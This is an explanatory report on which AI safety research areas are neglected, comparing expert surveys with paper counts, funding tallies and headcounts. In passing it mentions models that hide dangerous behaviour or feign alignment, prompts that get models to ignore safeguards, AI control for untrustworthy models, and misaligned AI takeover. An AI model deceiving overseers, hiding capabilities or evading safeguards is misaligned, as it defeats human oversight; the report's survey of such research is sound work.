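# Which AI safety research is neglected? Expert judgement compared with publication and funding data

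## What is being compared, and where does the evidence come from?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. Researchers and funders often call parts of the field neglected, meaning that they receive less effort than they should. One way to check such a claim is to compare specialists' opinions with existing counts of papers, grants and staff. The two do not always agree. When leaders of the field answered a survey in February 2026, technical safety research came 10th of 14 fields for extra resources, yet safety's share of the papers at three large machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

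Perhaps the leaders thought that technical research had already grown enough. Or the two figures may be largely unrelated, since the leaders compared technical research with work such as advocacy and policy, while the conference count is relative to the rest of machine learning. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what the research areas are, who works on them, who funds them, and how the work and funding are measured.

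### The research areas

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes technical AI safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The document came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries. It leaves out policy research, which many people in the field count as AI safety research. The definitions below mostly follow the glossary that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compiled for the *International AI Safety Report* and the list of topics that O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) drew up for specialists to rate in *Expert Survey*. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit.

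Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produced a given output. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, for example by finding the components that together carry out a step of a calculation. Alignment training covers methods that train a model to act as people intend. In the most familiar of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the model is rewarded for giving the kind of answers they preferred. RLHF works less well when answers are too long or technical for people to judge. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise systems in such cases, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

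Robustness research is work on making AI systems behave safely in a wide range of conditions, including under deliberate attack. Red-teaming is the organised search for weaknesses, such as prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where this could be dangerous. For example, an evaluator might compare how well people perform a hazardous laboratory task with a model's help and with only an internet connection. AI control is the design of monitoring and restrictions that would prevent harm even if the model were untrustworthy.

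Multi-agent safety is research on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The systems may collude, fail to coordinate, or spread a fault across a network. Cooperative AI, a closely related field, is research on helping AI systems and people reach outcomes that are good for all of them. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent would reason and decide, including an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements under which people build and use AI, and research on what those should be.

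These areas have no agreed boundaries. O'Brien and colleagues split technical research into 105 topics in 20 categories, and they put the control of untrusted models under robustness, next to defences against malicious prompts. Casper and Mindermann use only four broad headings (risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience), and their "control" covers any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention in it. Someone who ranks "control" by one scheme and counts its papers by the other will find a mismatch that has nothing to do with neglect.

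### Who does the work, and who pays

The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also employ safety researchers, though apparently not many. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that these researchers might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Universities publish a great deal of AI safety research, at least under a broad definition of the field. *AI safety*, a page of publication counts from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists the ten organisations with the most safety articles between 2019 and 2024. Eight are universities or public academies, with Carnegie Mellon first at 646 articles. Microsoft is tenth with 326.

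Smaller specialist organisations also work in the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built on 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, follows many of them from their founding. Redwood Research took up AI control, while ARC Evals (now METR) and Apollo Research became known for evaluations. Such non-profits depend largely on grants. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, obtained more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Since 2023, governments have set up their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and a Canadian institute that funds outside research. Start-ups selling interpretability or security tools raise money from investors who expect a return.

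AI companies pay for their own safety teams from budgets that do not appear in any list of grants. Outside the companies, philanthropy is the largest visible source of funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders have given and expect to give. Manifund is itself a small grant-making platform, and many of its figures are best guesses from public statements. The table shows the seven funders most useful to know about, as of 1 November 2026.

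| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60 million | $200 million |
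| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit; interests include cooperation between AI systems | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz's | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; mostly academic research | $10 million | $20 million |

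Some of these sums cover more than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million is for everything it supports. Longview's projection comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Funders also pass money to one another, so the rows overlap a little.

Government money arrived later and in large sums. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts the UK institute and its predecessor at about $159 million, another British agency, ARIA, at $74 million, and Canada's programme at $36.5 million. By its account, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That looks doubtful because *A Genealogy* records about $335 million in grants from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Manifund attributes to Coefficient Giving for 2025 alone.

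Several funds mix public, private and charitable money. The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Canada joined through CIFAR, a research organisation. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, and its funding totalled more than $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund paid out most of that in 2024 and 2025 and now appears to be winding down. One of its grants went to a University of Toronto project on how groups of AI agents use sanctions to regulate one another.

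### Four kinds of evidence

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for their judgement in a structured way, usually by survey. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated the topics they knew. Respondents judged each topic's importance (whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of a harm causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). These ratings provide information that paper counts can't, but they don't measure how much work a topic already gets. Some averages also come from very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of the topic that ranked first overall, on how new abilities emerge as models grow. Survey results also depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. Essays by individual researchers supply reasoning that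 a survey leaves out, though each gives only one person's view.

Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, citations and authors, so it covers only finished, public work. A research map sorts a literature into topics, using citation links, keywords, human readers or a language model. Both miss research that companies don't publish, and a simple count gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough. Keyword searches can also be too broad. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* had to drop the bare word "interpretability" from a search because it matched nearly all of general machine learning. Counts also lag behind current research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from 2026, extended the observatory's figures only to 2024, and those figures cover only articles in English.

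A funding tally adds up grants or budgets by research area, so it shows what funders were willing to pay for. The most reliable entries are itemised grants, which state the amount and the recipient. A funder's yearly totals may be much larger. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds $177 million in itemised grants from Open Philanthropy but about $305 million when it uses the funder's yearly totals, and adding the two would count the same money twice. Public lists are also incomplete. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, but Manifund could not find it in the funder's database. The biggest omission is probably what AI companies spend on their own researchers and the computing those researchers use.

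Headcounts estimate how many people work on an area, usually in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time. They can include company staff who don't appear in grant lists. Whoever does the counting must decide whom to include, and may count a professor who spends a third of the week on safety as a whole person, a fraction or not at all. A 2025 count put the total at about 1,100 FTE, a little over half in technical work. It listed 10 FTE at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, though a researcher there thought 18 was more accurate.

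### Who would use the comparison

A funder wants to know the marginal return, the extra good that the next dollar would do in one area compared with another. O'Brien and colleagues worry that without a ranking, funders will follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing style of research, and crowd out less publicised work that might achieve more. Specialists' ratings address that worry most directly, but a funding tally might show something the ratings would not, such as that somebody else has just put $20 million into the same topic. The problem is worst for funders with a lot of money and few staff. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named people on its AI resilience team, which covers safety among other things, and such a small team will likely have to rely on other people's assessments of the field.

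A student choosing a doctoral topic commits to it for several years, so they need to consider how crowded the area will be when they finish. An area can change substantially in less time than that. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a rough count of 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then commercial developers used these methods routinely, and much of the work was no longer specifically about safety. Funding opportunities also come and go. Schmidt Sciences ran calls for proposals on interpretability and on multi-agent safety in 2026, and both had closed by mid-August.

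Governments have an additional reason to care, because some safety research benefits countries that otherwise compete. Casper and Mindermann compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, and they offer their priorities partly as a guide for public research funding. Unlike a foundation, a government can also set standards or require companies to report incidents, so it needs to know whether an area's problem is a lack of research. For example, Casper and Mindermann judge the science on AI-generated child abuse imagery to be comparatively mature. They think protection is held back because developers have not agreed on common standards or adopted existing tools, and because users can too easily remove the safeguards.

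## What does it mean to call a research area neglected?

Developers may neglect protection against AI-generated abuse imagery even if researchers do not. Calling a whole research area neglected is similarly ambiguous, because people use the word in at least five senses and an area can be neglected in one sense but not another.

### Five senses of the word

People who call a research area neglected often mean only that it is *small in absolute terms*, with few researchers and little money. Agent foundations was an example in 2020. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020) estimated in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that about half of the world's progress in it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had a relatively small team on the subject. This sense of neglect is the easiest to check, but it is of little use to a funder because many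 small areas don't merit more work.

A stronger claim is that an area is *small for its importance*. According to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. Even someone who thinks factory farming matters a hundred times less than global health could call it small for its importance. However, it is easy to choose a comparison that makes an area look neglected. The essay *everything is neglected* points out that nearly every cause gets less than its ideal budget, and that every cause except the best funded can be compared with one that gets more. Americans spend about $15 billion a year on ice cream, which makes most charitable causes look underfunded. The essay recommends comparing an area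 only with the alternatives a donor is choosing between, and being as specific as possible. A funder of AI safety would then compare interpretability with, say, multi-agent safety rather than with the budget of the whole AI industry.

In effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good, "neglected" can also mean that one more person working on an area would do a lot of good, which is called a *high marginal return*. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* warns that newcomers hear "no one else is working on it" when effective altruists mean this. An area that nobody works on could have a marginal return of zero if nobody has any idea how to make progress.

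Critch's definition of neglect is different again. His essay rates ten research areas, mainly for their value in preventing human extinction or something comparably bad. He calls an area neglected if researchers have made little technical progress in it relative to how much he thinks the world needs. Such an area is *behind on progress*. He says he is not measuring "buzz", although buzz can predict progress because it draws people in. By this definition, a crowded field can be neglected if its main problems remain unsolved. For example, he describes human-robot interaction as established and vibrant, but still counts it as neglected because he would like all of AI research to move towards it. He suggests lower scores for readers who care about neglect because they want to shape a young field. The definition is weakened by disagreement about how much progress is enough, and Critch calls his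 own scores entirely subjective.

Finally, an area can be large and still *lack the right kind of work*. In 2020, Critch thought that research on fairness in machine learning was attracting plenty of excitement, but that very little of it dealt with the safety of society as a whole. Outside AI, the essay *Against neglectedness* notes that only four of the 76 British animal charities in a Wikipedia list seemed to focus on factory farming. The large literature on multi-agent systems raises the same issue, since most of it comes from outside safety research.

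### The three-factor formula

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours credits Coefficient Giving with the first version of this framework. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the quantitative version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and gives these definitions:

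- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three, "% of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness. That leaves

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar,

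which is the marginal return.

Suppose an area receives $5 million. Another $50,000 increases its resources by 1%. If a 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, and solving each 1% of the problem does 20 units of good, the $50,000 does 2 units of good. In an area that already receives $100 million, the same $50,000 adds only 0.05%, so it does a twentieth as much good if a 1% increase solves the same share of the problem and solving each 1% does the same amount of good.

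Some of the confusion over the word "neglected" arises because one person using the formula may mean only the neglectedness factor, while another means the product of all three factors. The neglectedness factor depends only on current resources, so on its own it shows whether an area is small in absolute terms. Multiplied by importance, it shows whether the area is small for its importance. The product of all three factors gives the marginal return.

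*Against neglectedness* objects that the exercise is pointless because the extra terms cancel, leaving only "good done per extra dollar". The algebra is correct, but the terms can still be easier to estimate separately. A funder can look up roughly how much money an area receives and ask specialists what a doubling of effort would achieve. Few people could say directly how much good $50,000 of interpretability research would do.

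The essay also notes that the formula breaks down when nobody works on a problem, since any effort is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

A more serious difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundaries of a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look better than a broad one, such as global health. An estimate must also use the same boundaries for importance and for resources. Someone who assessed the importance of all multi-agent risks but counted only papers with "cooperative AI" in the title would greatly exaggerate how neglected the area is.

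### Logarithmic returns

The formula becomes much simpler if every doubling of effort solves the same fraction of the problem. Going from $5 million to $10 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Mathematically, the fraction solved rises with the logarithm of the resources. Let *I* be the good done by solving the whole problem, *x* the resources so far and *k* a constant for how tractable the problem is. Then

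good done = *I* × (*k* ln *x* + constant),

and differentiating with respect to *x* gives

marginal return = *I* × *k* ÷ *x*.

If two areas are equally tractable, *k* is the same for both, so their marginal returns are proportional to importance divided by current effort.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this in research. Suppose a field contains many separate problems that vary enormously in difficulty. For example, ten might cost $1 million each to solve, ten $10 million and ten $100 million, with all of them equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first group, $100 million on the second and $1 billion on the third. Solving each group does the same amount of good, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same benefit.

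The result doesn't depend much on researchers choosing well. Cotton-Barratt also tried the case where they know nothing and work on every problem at once. In a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. But he assumes that difficulty and benefit are unrelated and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. He also says the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, which matters for the several areas of AI safety that are still young.

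### A worked example

Suppose two research areas are equally tractable. Area A has an importance of 10 and has received $100 million, while area B has an importance of 2 and has received $5 million.

| Area | Importance | Effort ($ millions) | Importance ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| A, counting only relevant spending | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

An extra dollar does four times as much good in B as in A, even though A is five times as important. Now suppose that only a tenth of A's $100 million paid for work relevant to the problem. A's effective effort is then $10 million, and an extra dollar does 2.5 times as much good in A as in B. If all of B's spending is relevant, the two areas break even when a quarter of A's is relevant, and A is the better choice below that.

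The same test has to apply to B. If only a tenth of A's spending and less than 40% of B's is relevant, B is again the more neglected field. Someone who looks for irrelevant work only in the large field will therefore be biased towards calling that field neglected.

The reversal also depends on what the new dollar pays for. If people in A spent it as they spent the rest, only ten cents would go to relevant work, and the return would drop from 1.0 back to 0.1. So A is a good choice only for a funder who can pick out the relevant projects rather than give to the field in general. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models both effects by dividing the relevance of an extra unit of work by the total amount of relevant work.

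With real data, a fourfold difference would be weak evidence. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and it has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100. A fourfold difference is about 1.2 points. A difference in tractability could also easily outweigh it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that tractability varies by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 between problems. People often hold tractability equal in a first comparison because importance and resources vary more across all the world's problems, but tractability may matter most when comparing two areas of AI safety.

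### Effort that has yet to arrive

An area that is small today may be certain to grow. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model counts all the relevant work that people will do before they need the solution, including future work. If B's total will reach $50 million by then while A's stays at $100 million, B's ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.04, and A looks better even when all of A's spending counts.

Commercial incentives are the most obvious reason to expect a research area to grow. Critch argued in 2020 that robustness to changing conditions was unlikely ever to be neglected, because companies can't sell AI products without it. He expected interpretability to become less neglected over the next decade, because companies would want to understand their own systems to develop them faster. He was less optimistic about research on preventing harmful side effects. Legal systems struggle to assign blame when harm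 arises from the interaction of several parties, so companies have less reason to prevent it. Commercial growth may also bring the wrong kind of work. Critch said he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if companies and armies directed all of it.

Future growth can also be a reason to start early, if work done now attracts more work later. Cotton-Barratt compared safety research for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with research for a world where it arrives in the 50 years after that. Using median guesses from colleagues, he found that if present work has no effect on future work, an extra unit of work is about three times as valuable when aimed at the earlier scenario. If each field grows in proportion to the work already put into it, research aimed at the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as research aimed at the earlier one. He had only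 five to eight guesses for each quantity, and they varied widely, so the exact numbers mean little, but they illustrate that which area is more valuable can depend on how future effort responds to present effort. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, he describes the task as partly predicting which kinds of work the field will have lots of.

### Objections to favouring small areas

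Very small fields may have rising returns. The first people in a field must define its problems, build its tools and persuade others that the subject is worth studying, and they may have few results to show. Feng argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. His example is solar power, which still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity despite enormous investment. *A cause can be too neglected* suggests judging an area by how much good it could do once the groundwork is done. That is sensible advice for a funder who can commit millions of dollars over several years, but a student choosing a topic can't assume that anyone else will follow. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm and may hold even in tiny fields, because early work also reveals whether the problem is more solvable than people thought.

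*Against neglectedness* raises a related objection about problems where partial progress is worth almost nothing, such as developing a vaccine or making advanced AI safe. If the last step brings nearly all the benefit, early and late contributions are equally necessary, and there seems to be no reason to prefer an uncrowded problem. Cotton-Barratt answers that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, its difficulty could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. The probability of a solution therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of effort, and the expected return on further work diminishes even though the actual result is all or nothing.

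An area may also be small because it is unpromising. 80,000 Hours accepts this and says neglectedness is a useful sign only when other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. For instance, the research may fall between two academic disciplines, companies may be unable to profit from a solution, or people may not care about those who would benefit, such as future generations. If none of these explanations fits, the most likely reason is that informed people looked at the area and saw little they could do.

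*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee a higher marginal return in more neglected areas. Diminishing returns mean that each dollar spent in an area does less than the previous one, but returns in a large area can start much higher or decline more slowly.

The last objection is that neglectedness may be counted twice. A specialist might rate an area as very tractable because hardly anyone has tried the obvious things. Multiplying that rating by a neglectedness score would reward the area again for being small. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this problem in informal uses of the framework. It avoids the problem by defining tractability as what doubling the effort would achieve and counting the size of the field only under neglectedness.

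O'Brien and colleagues worded their survey's tractability question in terms of a fixed sum, $10 million, so a careful respondent would already have considered how much others were spending. The importance and tractability ratings together are therefore closer to a judgement of marginal return than to the first two factors of the formula, so it would be a mistake to divide them by the number of papers on each topic.

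### Which evidence can test which sense

In the worked example, an analyst could report that A has received twenty times as much money as B, and a specialist could still call A neglected because nine-tenths of that money went to irrelevant work. Both would be right, because A is a large area that still lacks enough of the right work. The opposite disagreement can also occur, when a topic has almost no papers but specialists don't recommend it because they see no way to make progress.

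Better counts could still change the specialist's mind. If someone sorted A's grants by topic and found that a third were relevant, above the break-even point of a quarter, the specialist would have to accept that B was the better choice or dispute the sorting.

Whether an area is neglected may also depend on whether we count money or people. A reply to *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring effort as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, since each is of little use without the other. If returns to that combined effort are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar depends on the area's existing funding, and the value of an extra researcher depends on how many researchers it has. A student could then reasonably consider an area neglected because it has few researchers, even if it has so much funding that a donor would consider it crowded.

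| Sense of "neglected" | Publication counts and research maps | Funding tallies and headcounts | Expert elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small in absolute terms | Good test for published work | Good test, though tallies miss most company spending | Weak; specialists may misjudge the size of a field |
| Small for its importance | Measure effort only | Measure effort only | Supplies the importance |
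| High marginal return | Indirect, through current effort | Indirect, through current effort | Direct, but only as a judgement |
| Behind on progress | Poor; many papers may solve little | Poor; money may achieve little | Best of the three, if specialists agree on the goal |
| Short of the right work | Good if the map has fine enough topics | Possible with itemised grants | Needed to decide which work is relevant |
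| Any of these, in future | Past trends only | Trends and announced commitments | Forecasts |

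## Which areas have experts said are neglected?

In recent surveys, experts have mostly wanted more evaluations of dangerous capabilities, more research on interacting AI systems, and more advocacy and policy work. But survey organisers have seldom asked whether those areas get too little effort. They usually ask which areas are important or promising, or where more resources should go, and readers then treat high scores as evidence of neglect. Whether that is reasonable depends on the exact question and on who answered it.

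### The 2025 survey of technical research

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed of these surveys between December 2024 and March 2025. It covered 105 topics, and they looked for specialists in each one, mainly by inviting researchers who had led papers they considered good examples of work on that topic. They first contacted 470 researchers, then another 45 in February for topics that had drawn few answers. The 53 who took part chose the topics they knew and made 546 assessments, about five per topic. Roughly half of them were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

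For each topic, respondents said how far they agreed that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance) and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress (tractability), on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Neither statement mentions how much money or work the topic already gets. The authors multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These six topics scored highest:

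| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
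| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

Two multi-agent topics came next, while interpretability topics ranged from 13th place to 60th. The mathematical theory of how neural networks learn came last.

Based on these results, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for scalable oversight tools, multi-agent test environments and independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They call this work "undercapitalized relative to risk".

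The ratings support part of that claim, since high scores on both questions suggest a high marginal return. But they don't measure how much funding the topic already has. Specialists could give the same scores to a topic with $2 million a year and one with $200 million, if another $10 million would still pay for useful work in each.

A funder would also need to know that the money would do more good there than elsewhere. Respondents didn't have to make that comparison, because they had no fixed budget to divide and could agree with every statement. All but one of the 53 scored at least one topic 4 or higher on both questions. Different people also rated different topics, so the three specialists who gave the top topic full marks for importance may have been more generous than the nine who rated the monitoring of agents, or more attached to their own specialty.

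This problem is worse because six of the top ten topics have only three or four ratings per question. If one more person had rated the top topic's importance as "neutral", its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.13, and it would have shared fourth place. The same rating would have lowered the score for detecting hidden capabilities, which 16 people rated, by only 0.3 points. The case for detecting hidden capabilities is therefore stronger than its sixth place suggests.

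The survey may also miss the smallest topics, because topics that hardly anyone studies tend to have few specialists available to rate them. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 topics out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated them on one of the questions. These include every topic under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research.

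One of the recommendations, on scalable oversight, doesn't match the ranking. The five topics listed under scalable oversight came 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th out of 76. The recommendation may refer to the monitoring of AI agents, which came fourth but isn't one of those five.

O'Brien and colleagues have some other evidence of underfunding. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues also note that AI companies may have little incentive to look for hidden capabilities, since a model that appears less capable can more easily satisfy regulators. This weak incentive is a better reason to suspect neglect than the ratings, because it explains why companies might ignore a worthwhile problem.

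However, O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks. It also planned to spend $40 million across 21 topics, two of which concerned models that hide dangerous behaviour or pretend to be aligned. O'Brien and colleagues don't total the funding for each topic, which they would need to do to show that it was low relative to risk. In their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, they make the more modest claim that the rankings may help people decide how to use resources.

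The $10 million figure puts expensive work at a disadvantage. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain for hardware and software scored 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could fund such work with larger sums over longer periods. Security might have ranked much higher if the question had been about $100 million over five years.

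*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a similar split. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities separately for importance and cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, came fourth for importance but missed the top six for cost-effectiveness. In the 2025 survey it had scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. The experts thought the most cost-effective step would be a public collection of security tools and guidance, which is presumably much cheaper.

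Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, helped design the interviews and workshop behind that ranking. It could profit from the result because it sells the kind of red-teaming whose specifications came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation that was their main partner, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The ranking may still be right, but a funder should want confirmation from people who have no financial interest in it.

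### The February 2026 survey of leaders

The leaders who put technical research 10th of 14 fields in February 2026 were about to attend a summit on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. The organisers asked them whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each of several risks and fields, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. Unlike the 2025 survey, this one invited respondents to think about how the field divides its resources.

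The clearest result was support for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. This work averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future good as well as to avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, averaged −0.14.

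That last average combines opposing views. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

In a separate question, 58 respondents chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15%, or about nine people, chose technical safety research. Someone who ranked it fourth would have had to leave it out, so the low share doesn't show that respondents wanted to cut it. The question also treated all technical research as one field, so respondents couldn't indicate that, for example, AI control was badly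 underfunded and interpretability overfunded.

Respondents gave different reasons for their answers. One thought every issue on the list deserved much more support, so they focused on which ones "seem most neglected". Another wanted less spending on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies would probably deal with it in future. A third said the choice of fields depended heavily on who was giving the money and how they distributed it.

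After the organisers published the results, a critic objected that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some attendees might have wanted to expand every area. Others might have assumed a fixed total and marked down misaligned AI simply because it was a large area to take money from.

This ambiguity could explain the average of −0.14, which would have been roughly zero if eight of the 59 people had answered one step higher. It can't so easily explain the average of +0.78, because it would take about 46 steps down in total to bring that to zero.

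The critic thought the summit's reading list might also explain that result. Several widely read memos by prominent people had urged the field to prioritise AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put them high on the list. If attendees read the memos before answering, the survey partly measured how persuasive the memos were.

An organiser replied that the effect was real but probably smaller than the critic implied. Some talks and popular memos had emphasised this risk, and some people had read the memos before answering. But the organisers soon began ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and memos about the dangers of AI that does what its owners want did very well. Many attendees would already have had views, and many had probably answered before reading the memos, although the organiser did not have full data.

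The votes don't show whether attendees already agreed with the memos or were persuaded by them. Comparing the answers of people who had and hadn't read the memos would be more informative.

People also disagreed about whom the attendees represented. The critic estimated that people with the attendees' outlook account for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter named five groups with different outlooks, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people who work on multi-agent safety. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. The organiser accepted that the summit leaned towards one set of views, so its results are better evidence of what people with those views want than of what AI safety researchers in general think.

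### Does the field cover the right ground?

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents generally did not think that current research covered the plausible approaches to alignment well, or that it was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Of the existing research directions, they rated evaluations and interpretability the most promising and theoretical approaches the least.

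A researcher can, without contradiction, prefer the popular directions to the other existing ones and still think that something is missing, but a funder can't tell from the answer about coverage what that is. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious results, and that the field has settled for a good approach when a better one exists. They did not test this explanation. Their employer, AE Studio, also has an interest in the conclusion, because it pursues approaches it considers neglected, most of which would count as theory, an unpopular category.

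AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* summarises respondents' written answers to the question "What, if anything, do you think is neglected in the current alignment research landscape?" Several called for collaboration with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Others mentioned research on AI that works like the human brain, or worried that the field had no objective way to measure whether its research was achieving anything. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the answers, partly because its own staff held strong views, and did not report how many people gave each one.

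The respondents may not have been well placed to spot neglected areas. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, and about 60% had been involved in alignment for less than two years. People that new to a field may not know which ideas earlier researchers tried and abandoned.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would "reduce existential risk the most", which is mainly a question about importance rather than neglect. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six people for it and two against.

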